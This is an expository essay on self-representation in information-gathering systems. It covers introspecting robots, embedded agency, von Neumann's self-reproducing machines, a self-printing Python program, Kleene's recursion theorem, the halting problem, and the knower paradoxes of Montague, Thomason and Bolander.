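# Can an information-gathering system represent itself and its own inquiry?

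## What it would take for a system to represent itself and its own inquiry

An information-gathering system is anything that changes its stored representations by observing, asking, searching or reasoning. Examples include a person, a robot with a camera and a program that searches the web for its user. Most of what such a system stores is about other things, such as streets, prices and the weather. But it can also gather information about itself, including what it knows, what it has yet to find out, how it works and how much its methods can be trusted. Logicians, computer scientists and philosophers have studied how far a system can represent itself and its inquiry, and their results range from working constructions to proofs of impossibility.

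*Logical Theories for Agent Introspection* (Bolander, 2003) uses a simple example to show why a machine might need to represent its own knowledge. A robot's world is a floor with three blocks, which it must move into a required arrangement. It plans its moves using a knowledge base of three sentences: the black block is on the floor, the dotted block is on the black block, and the white block is on the floor. Somebody then adds a striped block and asks the robot to put it on top of the dotted one, but the knowledge base stays the same. The robot should ask where the striped block is, and Bolander argues that it can do this only if it registers that it does not know. Its three sentences are all about blocks, so it needs another sentence about the knowledge base itself. Bolander writes this sentence with a K for "it is known that": K¬K On(striped, white), or "I know that I do not know the striped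 block to be on the white one."

John McCarthy (1995), one of the founders of artificial intelligence, wrote that a robot will often have to conclude that its memory cannot settle a question and then look for the answer elsewhere.

A representation is a state inside a system that stands for something and can be right or wrong about it. The robot's sentence about the dotted block is a representation. If a child knocks the block to the floor while the camera is off, the sentence stays the same but becomes false. A dent in the robot's casing carries information about a past collision, but it isn't a representation because it can't be right or wrong about the collision. A self-representation is a system's representation of itself.

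The robot could get help without a sentence about its own knowledge. A programmer could write a single line of code that prints "Where is it?" whenever a search for a block's name finds nothing. The failed search leaves a trace in memory, which counts as a very minimal kind of representation because it can be wrong (perhaps the block is stored under another name). But nothing else in the robot can use that trace. Amir, Anderson and Chaudhri make roughly this distinction in *Report on DARPA Workshop on Self-Aware Computer Systems*, an account of a 2004 meeting held by the US military's research agency. They distinguish self-monitoring, which requires no general reasoning and which they find in operating systems and insects, from explicit self-awareness, where the system holds information about itself in a form that its general reasoning can use.

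Their best illustration is KRAKEN, a program that the company Cycorp built to collect knowledge by asking users questions. Early versions did not represent their own goals or the questions they were asking, so they could not work out whether a question was worth asking, phrase it to fit the earlier conversation, or recognise that their questions might be annoying the user. Cycorp responded by storing a record of the whole conversation in the knowledge base, where the program could reason about it. Bolander's "only if" therefore looks about right for a system that has to choose among many questions, though too strong for a robot with one preset question.

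KRAKEN lacked a representation of its own inquiry. Friedman (2019), in *Inquiry and Belief*, treats an inquiry as an activity with a start and an end, throughout which the inquirer holds some question open. Actions alone are not enough. An actor preparing for a role could shadow a detective all day and knock on the same doors without trying to find out who robbed the bank. A detective who takes the matter to be closed is not inquiring either. Friedman imagines Inspector Morse, the fictional Oxford policeman, after an old enemy has planted false memories in his head and false evidence in his flat. Morse is wrongly convinced that he committed the murder himself. He goes to the scene and asks questions to keep up appearances, but he is no longer trying to find out who did it, because he considers the question settled.

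An inquiry in this sense involves a question, a method, the information the system already has, and a stopping point. The robot's question is where the striped block is. Its method might be to ask the user or to sweep the room with the camera, its information is three sentences about other blocks, and the inquiry stops when a position for the striped block enters the knowledge base. A system can have all four without representing any of them. Friedman warns against defining inquiry in a way that requires thoughts about one's own mind, because very simple creatures inquire. A rat exploring a maze may well have an open question, whether or not it represents itself as having one.

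### Six objects and four strengths

"Itself" could mean at least six different things for a system to represent, and the blocks robot could represent some of them but not others.

| Object | What the blocks robot would have to represent |
|---|---|
| Design | Its program and the layout of its hardware |
| Present state | Its battery charge, its free memory, the position of its arm |
| Beliefs | That its knowledge base puts the dotted block on the black one |
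| Open questions | That it has still to find out where the striped block is |
| Future conclusions | Where it will end up placing the striped block in its knowledge base, and what it will then do |
| Reliability | How often its camera mistakes one block for another |

Machines can have better access to their own present state than people have to theirs. McCarthy (2004) pointed out in *Notes on Self-Awareness* that a programmer can make every component of a machine's memory readable by the program that runs on it. People cannot read their own neurons that way. But a system that can read its memory does not necessarily know what it believes. McCarthy held that we cannot express what a person or robot knows about its situation in terms of neural or machine states. A robot could print out every bit it contains and still lack the sentence "my knowledge base puts the dotted block on the black one."

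Open questions need a row of their own because missing information alone doesn't show what the robot is trying to find out. For example, the robot has no record of the population of Peru, but it isn't looking for that information.

A machine's present state is easy to confuse with the reliability of its self-representations, and an example from McCarthy separates the two. A machine may represent that its battery is low, which is a fact about its present state. It may also represent that it will be aware whenever its battery is low, which is a claim about how far its other self-representations can be relied on. If the sensor is broken, it should instead represent that it might not detect a low battery.

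Claims about any of the six also vary in strength. A representation is partial if it covers some of its object and complete if it covers all of it. It is accurate if it is right in what it covers, and guaranteed if its construction or a proof ensures that it would be right in every case that could arise. A representation can be either complete or accurate without being both. A battery gauge is very partial but may be perfectly accurate, while last month's printout of a program is complete but wrong wherever somebody has edited the program since. Some accurate self-representations also require little self-knowledge. "I believe that some of my beliefs are false," one of Bolander's examples, is very likely true of anybody who holds it, even if they have no idea which beliefs those are.

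Six objects, each at four strengths, give twenty-four claims, and the sentence "it cannot represent itself" could deny any one of them. If it means that a machine cannot represent any part of its present state, it is false, since a phone can display its own battery charge. If it means that a machine cannot hold a complete record of its present state, the issue is memory, since the record would take up some of the memory it records. If it means that a machine cannot be guaranteed to foresee its own conclusions, it is provably true for some machines, for reasons unrelated to memory. Proving one of these denials does not show that no system can know itself, because that conclusion denies all twenty-four claims.

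### Being part of the world one represents

Many standard theories of rational action leave the agent out of the world it reasons about, so they don't address how an agent could represent itself or its own inquiry. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the problem with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Emmy is embedded, meaning that she is part of the world she represents and is trying to change. Her choices are facts about that world, she is made of the same sort of parts as the rest of it, and she is smaller than it is.

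Like Alexei, AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, is outside the environment it reasons about. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives more weight to simpler ones. But no computer program could carry out AIXI's calculations, so none of these environments contains AIXI.

Bolander's robot starts out like Alexei. As long as all its sentences are about blocks, the model (the knowledge base) is entirely separate from the thing modelled (the floor and what stands on it). Once the robot adds a sentence about its own knowledge, the two are no longer separate, because the knowledge base is now one of the things it describes.

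Demski and Garrabrant conclude from Emmy's size that she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of her environment. Her size alone does not establish this, because a short description can capture a very large object if the object is regular enough, as a few words capture a chessboard with a billion squares. The conclusion does hold if the world has more irregular detail than Emmy has memory, which is surely the usual case. But it applies to the world as a whole, so it does not rule out her having a complete description of her own design, which is only a small part of the world.

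An embedded system also has more to predict. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), a mathematical theory from a group at Google, describes agents that predict their own actions as well as what they will perceive, so they begin uncertain about both themselves and their surroundings. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) shows that predicting actions and predicting perceptions are different tasks, and that an internal state good enough for one is not necessarily good enough for the other.

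Their example is an environment that consists of one hidden bit. One action resets the bit by a fair coin toss and the other leaves it alone, and after either action the agent gets a noisy reading. To predict the readings under every possible run of actions, a model needs infinitely many states, because the agent might leave the bit alone for any number of steps, and each further reading can shift the odds on the bit's value. If the agent is a controller with three memory states that never leaves the bit alone more than twice in a row, a model of what it will do needs only finitely many states, and so does a model of the controller and bit together. The agent therefore takes fewer states to model than the world does, although talk about the mystery of self-knowledge would suggest the reverse. The example does not show the controller modelling itself, though, because three memory states are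 too few to hold the model that describes it.

### The liar, and a machine that does the opposite

Once a system represents its own representations, some of them can be about themselves. Self-reference alone does not create a paradox. "This sentence has five words" is true, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) gives the example "This sentence contains four words", which is merely false.

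The liar sentence is another matter. Let L be the sentence "L is not true." Suppose that L is true. Then things are as L describes them, so L is not true. Suppose instead that L is not true. That is exactly what L states, so L is true. Each supposition leads to its own denial. In numbers, write 1 for true and 0 for not true, and let v be the value of L. The wording of L requires that v = 1 − v, and neither 0 nor 1 satisfies the equation. Mathematicians call a value that a transformation leaves unchanged a fixed point. Swapping 0 and 1 has no fixed point, and L demands one. Self-reference supplies the loop and "not" supplies the swap. (This is not the only recipe for paradox. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, in 1985 Yablo made one with no self-reference at all, from an endless series of sentences, each to the effect that all the later ones are untrue.)

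The same equation applies to a simple machine with a slot that accepts a forecast, either 0 or 1, of the digit the machine is about to print. The machine reads the forecast and prints the other digit. A correct forecast p would have to satisfy p = 1 − p, which neither 0 nor 1 does, so no forecast put into the slot is ever correct.

Reasoning about the liar sentence L leads to a contradiction, so we have to revise our assumptions about truth, but the machine involves no contradiction. It works, it prints a digit, and the forecast is wrong. We only have to give up the idea of a forecaster who is right about every machine, including those that read the forecast first.

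This is a diagonal argument in its smallest form. A diagonal argument is a proof that builds an item which differs from every item on a list, or from a system's description of it. The name comes from the version that Georg Cantor published in 1891. Given a list of endless rows of 0s and 1s, one under another, we can build a new row by taking the first digit of the first row, the second digit of the second row and so on down the diagonal, and swapping each one. The new row differs from the first row in the first place, from the second row in the second place, and so on, so it is not on the list, however long the list is. The contrary machine needs only one row and one column. With "stops" and "runs for ever" in place of the two digits, the same reversal proves that no program can examine any other program and tell in every case whether it will stop. Strachey (1965), in *An impossible program*,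 called this result a piece of programmers' folklore.

More knowledge would not solve the forecaster's problem. Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows the position and momentum of every particle in a deterministic universe and can therefore predict everything that will happen in it. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019) puts this intelligence in communication with a contrary device, which is physically possible, and forces the intelligence to reveal its prediction. Even if the intelligence knows every fact about how the device works, no prediction it can reveal will be correct.

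But the argument fails if the set-up changes slightly. If the forecaster seals the forecast in an envelope until the machine has printed its digit, the machine cannot reverse the forecast, which may well be right. If an engineer rewires the machine to print whatever digit it reads, every forecast comes true, since 0 and 1 are now both fixed points. The argument works only where the forecast reaches the machine in time and the machine responds by reversing it. When one system forecasts another, it is easy enough to keep the forecast from reaching the other system. This is harder when a system forecasts itself, because the forecast is then one of its own internal states, and whatever it does next may depend on that state.

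## How a system can contain a complete description of itself

Suppose an engineer tries to store a complete description of the blocks robot's design on a memory card inside the robot. The card is part of the robot, so a complete description has to cover the card and everything written on it. It must contain a description of the description, then a description of that, and so on without end. If this objection is right, no finite system can describe its own design completely.

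John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped design the early electronic computers, met the same objection in the late 1940s when he asked whether a machine could build a copy of itself. A machine that builds another seems to need both a full plan of the other machine and the tools to carry it out, which would make the builder more complicated than anything it can build. Von Neumann later worked with machines that are patterns of cells on a grid, where he could calculate how much space a plan needs. A plan that lists the state of every cell, with commas between the entries, takes up more than twice as many cells as the area it describes, so it cannot fit inside the machine.

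### One blueprint, used twice

Von Neumann's solution has three working parts and a tape. The builder, A, reads a description of any machine from a tape and assembles that machine. The copier, B, copies any tape mark for mark, without interpreting the marks. The controller, C, switches A and B on and off. The tape describes A, B and C, but not itself.

C first starts A, which reads the tape and builds a new A, B and C. C then starts B, which copies the tape and attaches the copy to the new machine. The result is the same as the original, an A, B and C with a tape that describes them. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, credits this double use of the tape with avoiding the regress. Pesavento, in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, likewise describes a design that interprets one tape in two ways.

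Von Neumann designed A, B and C to work on any tape, so an engineer can finish designing them before anyone writes the tape that describes them. This was his answer to the apparent circularity of using a description of C to define what C does.

The engineer can treat the memory card the same way. The card describes every part of the robot except the card's own contents, and the robot has one standing rule, which is to complete the description by adding a copy of those contents. The finite card and finite rule together determine a complete description of the robot, including what is on the card.

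A complete self-description can still be inaccurate. Von Neumann considered adding a device, D, to the machine and a description of D to its tape. If a random change alters that description, the machine still contains the old D while its tape describes a different one. Its offspring will have the new D and a tape that matches.

### A program that prints itself

The same method works for text. The task is to write a program that outputs its own text without opening the file that contains it. A single print command with the whole program between its quotation marks cannot do this, because the quoted text would have to contain the print command and the quotation marks as well as itself, which would make it longer than itself.

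Three lines of the programming language Python are enough:

```
plan = ['print("plan =", plan)', 'for line in plan: print(line)']
print("plan =", plan)
for line in plan: print(line)
```

The first line stores a list named "plan", which contains the program's second and third lines as two pieces of text. Python does not run them there because they are in quotation marks. The second line prints the word "plan", an equals sign and the list, including its brackets and quotation marks, which reproduces the first line. The third line prints each piece of text without its quotation marks, which reproduces the second and third lines and completes the copy of the program.

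The list serves the same purpose as von Neumann's tape. It describes the second and third lines but not the first. The program still reproduces all of its text because it uses the list twice, once with the quotation marks and once without.

The program doesn't have to print its own text. A programmer could have it assemble the same characters in memory and use them for something else, such as counting its commas or checking its spelling, as long as the plan includes the lines of code for that task.

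### Kleene's recursion theorem

The logician Stephen Kleene had already proved in 1938 that programs of every kind can do this. Jones (2013), in *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability*, states Kleene's second recursion theorem in terms of programming languages. Take any program p that accepts two inputs. Then there is a program e that accepts one input, d, and does exactly what p would do if somebody gave it the text of e together with d:

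e(d) = p(e, d)

A programmer can therefore write p assuming that its first input will be the text of the running program. The theorem guarantees that a program exists for which this assumption is true.

The proof relies on the s-m-n theorem, an earlier result about setting one of a program's inputs in advance. By this theorem, there is a program, here called preset, that takes a two-input program q and a value a, and returns a one-input program with a already written into it. Running preset(q, a) on d gives the same result as running q on a and d. For example, given the value 3 and a program that multiplies two numbers, preset returns a program that triples its input. In Jones's version, preset removes the first input from q's list of inputs and inserts a line that sets it to a.

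The proof then takes three steps.

1. Given p, write a program r that accepts a program q and a value d, works out preset(q, q), and runs p on the result and d. So r(q, d) = p(preset(q, q), d).
2. Let e be preset(r, r), which is r with its own text written in as its first input.
3. Run e on any d. Because e is r with its first input set to r, e(d) = r(r, d). By the definition of r, this equals p(preset(r, r), d). But preset(r, r) is e, so e(d) = p(e, d).

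In preset(r, r), the text of r appears once as a program to run and once as data for that program, just as von Neumann's tape is used in two ways. Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, calls von Neumann's proof essentially identical to Kleene's earlier one and finds it hard to imagine that von Neumann did not know of it. Wolpert also repeats a story that when Kleene's students asked how he had found such a short and tricky argument, he answered, perhaps jokingly, that he had just "fiddled around".

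What e can do depends on the choice of p. If p returns its first input, e prints itself. If p returns 1 when its two inputs match and 0 when they don't, e recognises its own text and rejects every other. If p can run its first input on a smaller number, e can call itself, even in a language with no command for doing so. Jones uses this last method to compute factorials (such as 4 × 3 × 2 × 1), but it can be very slow. In one implementation that Jones describes, computing the factorial of n made the interpreter, the program that runs other programs, run itself through n layers, and the time grew exponentially. The designers avoided this by adding a symbol that stands for the text of the current program, which was easy because the interpreter must already have that text.

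### The same construction in arithmetic

Sentences can refer to themselves in the same way, even in a language that has no words for "this sentence" and whose sentences can only be about numbers. The first step is to give every formula of arithmetic a number, much as a computer stores text as digits. A formula such as "x is even" has a gap for a number, marked by x. Let diag(n) be the number of the sentence produced by writing the number n into the gap in formula number n. This calculation is mechanical and can be expressed in arithmetic.

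For any formula F, let H be the formula "F holds of diag(x)", and let h be H's number. Writing h into the gap in H gives the sentence "F holds of diag(h)", which we'll call G. Here diag(h) is the number of the sentence we get by writing h into formula number h. That formula is H, so the sentence is G. Arithmetic can prove each of these steps, so it can prove that G is true if and only if F holds of G's own number. Logicians call this the diagonal lemma. The function diag applies a formula to its own number, just as preset(q, q) applies a program to its own text.

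If F means "has no proof", then G is equivalent to the statement that G has no proof. Kurt Gödel used this sentence in 1931 to show that arithmetic is incomplete. If some formula of arithmetic meant "is not true", G would be the liar sentence and arithmetic would contradict itself, so no such formula exists if arithmetic is consistent. The lemma also rules out avoiding the liar paradox by forbidding sentences to mention themselves. Any language that can express ordinary facts about adding and multiplying already contains sentences equivalent to claims about themselves, so the ban would have to cover much of arithmetic too.

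### Complete knowledge of one's own mechanism

The computer scientist John Case treats Kleene's theorem as a model of self-knowledge. In *Machine Self-Reference*, Case illustrates the theorem with a robot that has a transparent front and stands before a mirror and a writing board. The robot sees its whole mechanism in the mirror and copies it onto the board, correcting for the reversal of left and right. It can then use the copy in any calculation its builders have provided for. Case calls this "perfect (low-level) self knowledge".

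A program built by Kleene's method can describe its own design without ever inspecting itself. The way it is constructed guarantees that the description is complete and accurate, at least until someone edits the program.

In *Machine Self-Reference And The Theater Of Consciousness*, Case argues that a machine cannot contain a complete model of itself and can only create one outside itself. Whether one accepts this depends mostly on where the machine ends. The Python program starts with a plan that is shorter than the program. The full text exists only once the program has written it on a screen or in working memory, neither of which is part of the program's text. Likewise, the robot's board holds a complete description of the robot, but not of the robot together with the board and what is now written on it. If we count working memory as part of the system, as we usually would for a computer,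 the system does contain a full description of its program, but not of its present state, because that state includes the description.

The robot could have a complete low-level description of itself on its board, including every gear and wire, and still not have worked out that it is a machine for adding numbers. Kleene's theorem provides only the description, and the robot would need further computation to understand it.

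### A computer that simulates the universe around it

Wolpert applies the theorem to a universe with a computer in it. Can the computer calculate a future state of the whole universe, including its own state at that time? The regress objection suggests it can't, because the simulated universe would contain a simulated computer running its own simulation, and so on.

Wolpert's universe has two parts, the computer and everything else, and it changes in discrete steps according to fixed laws. If w is the state of the surroundings at the start and n is the program in the computer, then a function g(t, w, n) gives the state of the whole universe after t steps. Wolpert assumes that a computer program could calculate g, and that the computer in this universe can run any program, with as much extra memory as it needs.

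For a fixed time t, the formula g(t, w, n) describes a program with two inputs, a computer program n and a state of the surroundings w. By Kleene's theorem, there is a program n that takes only w as input and outputs g(t, w, n), where n is its own text. If the computer is loaded with this program and given the state of the surroundings, it will eventually stop with the complete state of the universe at time t in its memory, including the computer's own state at that time. The regress does no harm because the program needs only its own text, the starting state of everything else and the laws, so it never has to run an endless series of nested computers.

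But Wolpert also proves that the computer always finishes after time t. Suppose it finished at t or earlier. The rules require it to stop once it has its answer and leave that answer in memory, so its memory at t would hold the answer. The answer describes both the surroundings at t and the contents of the memory at t. The memory would therefore hold a string that contains all of itself plus something else, which is impossible for a finite string. Here the regress objection is sound. A system cannot hold a complete record of its present state and surroundings, but it can hold a complete record of how both were a little earlier.

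One of Wolpert's examples makes self-description less mysterious. A computer copies down the initial state of its surroundings, then only counts until time t. It then uses the copy to calculate what its surroundings were like at t, and adds its own state at t, which is easy to give because it was only counting. Wolpert admits that this is a mild form of cheating, but it satisfies the definition. In every case, the computer finishes its answer after the "future" state it set out to simulate has passed, so the result does not help a system predict what it will do.

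Wolpert also concludes that we might be living in a simulation that we ourselves are running, with two identical, equally real instances of us. This conclusion depends not only on the mathematics but also on our universe satisfying the two assumptions, which Wolpert leaves open, and on assuming that simulated people are as real as the people who run the simulation.

### What the code leaves undecided

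A system that has its own full code might still be unable to predict what the code will do. For example, no program can correctly determine, for all programs, whether they will ever stop.

Sealing the forecast in an envelope protected the forecaster from the contrary machine. This protection fails if the forecaster is itself a program, because the contrary machine can include a copy of that program and run it to get the forecast.

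Suppose, then, that there is a program called halts. Given the text of any program, it always finishes and outputs either "stops" or "runs for ever", and it is always right. By Kleene's theorem, a programmer can write another program, contrary, with these instructions:

1. Obtain the full text of this program.
2. Run halts on that text.
3. If the output is "stops", go round in a loop for ever.
4. If the output is "runs for ever", stop.

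If halts outputs "stops" for contrary, contrary runs for ever, and if it outputs "runs for ever", contrary stops. Halts is wrong in both cases, so no program can always be right about whether programs stop. Complete self-description does not remove this limit, and the proof depends on it, because contrary needs its own text to look up the prediction and reverse it.

Fixed points also show that halts cannot exist. Jones mentions Hartley Rogers's version of Kleene's theorem, by which every mechanical way of rewriting programs leaves the behaviour of at least one program unchanged. If halts existed, we could use it to rewrite every program that stops into one that runs for ever, and every program that runs for ever into one that stops. That rewriting would change the behaviour of every program, which Rogers's version rules out.

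The result leaves open how much we can find out about any particular program. Suppose a more cautious version of `halts` never produces an answer for some programs, and `contrary` is one of them. Then `contrary` waits at its second instruction forever. We can see that it never stops, although this version of `halts` never gives that answer. We can also run a program and watch it. If it stops, we know that it halts, but if it is still going after a million steps, it might stop at the next one or never.

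Rice's theorem extends the result from stopping to every property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and that some programs have and others lack. No program can determine, for every program, whether that program has such a property. The proof needs only a small change to contrary. Suppose a program called test could detect the property, and pick one program that has the property and one that lacks it. The new contrary obtains its own text and runs test on it. If test outputs yes, contrary behaves like the program that lacks the property, and otherwise it behaves like the program that has it, so test is wrong about contrary in both cases.

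This limit does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it has more than a hundred lines, which another program can easily check. But giving the right position for every block in every arrangement is a property of behaviour, so no general test can determine, for every program, whether it is reliable in this sense. An engineer may still be able to prove that the blocks robot's particular program is reliable.

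Wolpert uses Rice's theorem to show that no program can determine, for every possible universe, whether that universe can simulate itself, or whether it can do so only up to a certain time. The theorem does not exclude a proof about one particular universe, so Wolpert goes too far in concluding that we could never be sure that our own universe's simulation of itself will stay accurate.

Running a program is also different from answering general questions about it. *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) argues that no algorithm can establish some truths about physics, and concludes that our universe cannot be a simulation. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) replies that this conclusion follows only if the universe must solve an undecidable problem to get from one state to the next. The reply seems right, because a computer can run a program step by step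 without being able to tell whether it will ever stop.

A programmer can avoid the halting problem by using a weaker language. Jones carries out Kleene's construction in a language called TINY, which has no tests or loops, so every program finishes after a fixed number of steps. A TINY program can still obtain its own full text. Nobody could write contrary in TINY, because contrary has to test the output of halts and then, in one case, loop. Case reports a related theorem by Jim Royer that neither self-reference nor "if-then-else" can be built from the other alone, but the two together are enough to build every other control structure. The lack of tests and loops also severely limits TINY, since a program can examine only a fixed part of its input, however long the input is.

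## Beliefs about one's own beliefs and the paradox of the knower

A robot that has a full copy of its own program may still lack the sentence "I do not know where the striped block is." Bolander writes such sentences with a K, meaning "it is known that," which can be added to the robot's language in two ways. One lets the robot describe its own knowledge in general terms, but it can also lead to a contradiction.

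A knowledge operator goes in front of a sentence to make a longer sentence, as "not" does. It turns On(striped, white) into K On(striped, white), or "I know that the striped block is on the white one." A knowledge predicate attaches to the name of a thing, as "heavy" does. Here the things are sentences, which we can name by quoting or numbering them. The robot's claim then becomes K("On(striped, white)"), or "'The striped block is on the white one' is a sentence I know."

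For claims about one particular sentence, the two versions are nearly equivalent. They differ when the robot needs the words "every" or "some". Logicians express these with variables, which take the place of names, as in "some x is heavy". The knowledge predicate applies to names, so a variable can follow it, as in "I know some x". But the operator needs a whole sentence after it, so "I know that x" is ungrammatical, like "it is not the case that Tuesday".

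Suppose the robot has to register that it knows nothing about the striped block. With the operator, it can go through the possible positions: for every object x, I do not know that x is on the striped block, or that it is not, or that the striped block is on x, or that it is not. If the robot also stores colours and weights, a programmer has to add a clause for each. With the predicate, one sentence covers everything:

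¬∃x (About(x, striped) ∧ Kx)

In words, there is no sentence x such that x is about the striped block and I know x.

Bolander also imagines a program called Ole that sends two others, Bill and Sue, to search the internet for information about cool jazz. When they report back, Ole works out that Bill has visited every site that Sue has. Ole can conclude that Bill knows everything Sue knows about cool jazz, so it can question only Bill and give Sue another job. Expressing "everything Sue knows" again requires a variable. A defender of operators could add a new operator for "knows at least as much as", but McCarthy objected to this kind of fix because people make up such notions when they need them, and he thought a program should be able to do so as easily as it adds a new predicate.

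### A truth the robot cannot know

The predicate soon causes trouble. Let N be the robot's new sentence, "I know no sentence about the striped block." Bolander counts a sentence as being about the block if it contains the block's name, so N is itself about the block. Suppose that the robot knows N. Whatever it knows is true, so it knows no sentence about the striped block. It therefore does not know N, which contradicts the supposition.

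N may well have been true while the robot had no information about the block, but it became false when the robot added it to the knowledge base. Perlis (1988), in *Languages with Self-Reference II*, gives a simpler case. Suppose an agent has exactly two beliefs. If it comes to believe that it has exactly two, it has three, and the new one is false. If it had instead come to believe that it has at least two, the new belief would have been true.

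So far there is no paradox, because N can be true without the robot knowing it. The paradox of the knower, which David Kaplan and Richard Montague published in 1960, starts the same way. Let S be the sentence "The robot does not know S." Suppose the robot knows S. Nobody can know something false, so S is true. But then the robot does not know S, which contradicts the supposition. Therefore the robot does not know S.

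That is what S states, so we have proved S. This is odd but consistent. We know S, a second robot could know it too, and only the robot that S is about cannot. But the argument is short and uses no information that the robot lacks, so a robot that reasons well enough can prove S for itself. If a proof is enough for knowledge, the robot then knows S, although we have shown that it does not.

### Montague's theorem

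If the robot's language has a knowledge predicate and basic arithmetic, S cannot be dismissed as a trick of English and left out, because the diagonal lemma supplies a sentence S that arithmetic proves equivalent to ¬K("S"). In 1963 Montague used such a sentence to prove that four assumptions about knowledge contradict one another.

| Assumption | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Whatever the system knows is true | K("p") → p |
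| Known truth | The system knows that whatever it knows is true | K("K("p") → p") |
| Logic | The system knows the truths of logic and basic arithmetic | K("p") for each such p |
| Consequence | If the system knows p, and knows that p implies q, it knows q | K("p → q") → (K("p") → K("q")) |

The proof, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, follows the informal argument closely.

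1. Suppose K("S"). By Truth, S. But S is equivalent to ¬K("S"), so ¬K("S"). The supposition contradicts itself, which proves ¬K("S").
2. Since ¬K("S") is equivalent to S, this also proves S.
3. The system knows both of the premises we have used. By Logic, it knows that S is equivalent to ¬K("S"). By Known truth, it knows that if K("S") then S.
4. S follows from these two premises by logic alone. By Logic and Consequence, the system therefore knows S, so K("S").
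5. Steps 1 and 4 contradict each other.

If a robot reasons by ordinary logic, a single contradiction in its knowledge base makes its reasoning useless, because it can then infer anything. Suppose the knowledge base contains both p and not-p. From p, the robot can infer "p or q," where q is any claim, true or false. Since it also has not-p, it can rule out p and conclude q.

No real robot knows everything that follows from what it knows, as Consequence requires, but the proof needs only a few short inferences, so a robot with modest reasoning powers could complete it. Perlis also gives a version without Consequence, using only Truth and the rule that the system knows whatever it can prove. Step 2 proves S, so by this rule the system knows S. An engineer who used the same language and assumptions in a theory about the robot would reach the same contradiction, even if the robot itself did not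 hold them.

Montague's theorem strengthens one that Alfred Tarski published in the 1930s. Tarski held that an adequate truth predicate must make "p" true if and only if p, for every sentence p. If a theory that includes arithmetic had such a predicate for the sentences of its own language, the diagonal lemma would produce the liar sentence and the theory would be inconsistent. If we read the predicate as "known", Tarski's condition describes a system that knows every truth and nothing else, which hardly anybody expects to build. Montague's assumptions are much weaker, but they still lead to a contradiction.

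### Belief instead of knowledge

Richmond Thomason showed in 1980 that we cannot avoid Montague's theorem just by dropping Truth and settling for belief, which can be false. Let B stand for "the system believes", and let S now be equivalent to ¬B("S"). Suppose the system believes that its beliefs are true, believes logic and arithmetic, and believes whatever follows from its beliefs. Steps 3 and 4 of Montague's proof still work, because they relied only on the system's acceptance of Truth, not on Truth itself. The system therefore believes S, and so also believes ¬B("S").

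Thomason's remaining assumption is that when the system believes something, it believes that it does. Since it believes S, it also believes B("S"). It now believes both B("S") and ¬B("S"), and because it believes whatever follows from its beliefs, it believes every sentence. The contradiction is only in the system's beliefs, but our own theory of the system becomes contradictory too if we add that the system never believes both a sentence and its negation.

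Bolander derives a contradiction even without assuming that the system believes that all its beliefs are true. He assumes that the system believes logic and arithmetic, believes what follows from its beliefs, and never believes both a sentence and its negation. He also assumes that it has perfect introspection, meaning that if it believes something, it believes that it does, and if it does not, it believes that it does not.

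If this system believes S, it also believes ¬B("S"), because the two are equivalent. By introspection it believes B("S") too, and we have assumed that it never holds such a pair of beliefs. So it does not believe S. By introspection, it then believes ¬B("S"), and therefore believes S after all.

Perfect introspection would give a system a complete and accurate representation of its own beliefs, one of the six objects listed at the start. Bolander's theorem rules out perfect introspection for a consistent believer that draws every logical consequence of its beliefs and can generalise about them with a predicate. The same assumptions are consistent if a belief operator replaces the predicate.

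### Operators and levels

The simplest repair is therefore to go back to operators. The usual operator logics have nothing like the diagonal lemma, so nobody can write S in them. But we then lose the general sentences about Bill, Sue and the striped block that made the predicate attractive.

The standard account of K as an operator has another problem. On this account, the robot knows p if p is true in every situation that its information leaves open. If the dotted block hides part of the floor, the robot's information leaves open situations with and without a white block behind it, so the robot does not know whether a white block is there. This works well for facts about blocks. But logically equivalent sentences are true in exactly the same situations, so a robot that knows one automatically knows the other, even if proving that they are equivalent would take a year. Treating K as a predicate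 need not have this consequence, because we can put one sentence on the list of known sentences and leave the other off. Logicians have also found ways to avoid the problem while keeping K as an operator, for example by allowing impossible situations.

An older approach, which Tarski used for truth, is to divide the predicate into levels. For knowledge, one predicate would apply only to sentences about the world, a second only to sentences that contain at most the first predicate, and so on. S cannot be formed, because it would have to be on a higher level than itself. The robot keeps its variables, but each predicate covers only sentences on lower levels.

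Levels also exclude many harmless sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1975 example from Saul Kripke. Jones asserts that most of what Nixon says about Watergate is false, and Nixon asserts that everything Jones says about Watergate is true. Each assertion would have to be on a higher level than the other, so a language with levels cannot contain both. Yet they lead to a paradox only if all of Jones's other statements are true and exactly half of Nixon's other statements are false. The same restriction would apply to two robots that each keep a record of how far to trust the other's beliefs.

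### Restricting the assumptions

A less drastic repair keeps the whole language but restricts which sentences the assumptions about knowledge apply to. Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque proved in 1988 that Montague's assumptions are consistent if we apply them only to what they called regular sentences. In a regular sentence, K applies only to the quotation of another regular sentence, never to a variable. But an operator could already express every regular sentence. The robot can write down "I know nothing about the striped block", but it cannot use the assumptions to reason with that sentence.

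Michael Morreau and Sarit Kraus extended the result in 1998 to some sentences that generalise over knowledge, such as "the system says only what it takes to be true". Their extension needs a more complicated language, with a special kind of variable and a predicate P that picks out the sentences the variables cover. Bolander also finds a gap in the theorem, which is that the axioms don't require P to pick out any sentences. If it picks out none, every claim of the form "for all sentences in P" is trivially true, and the theorem adds almost nothing to the earlier one. Bolander accepts that Morreau and Kraus did not intend this, and P is not empty in the model they use in their proof.

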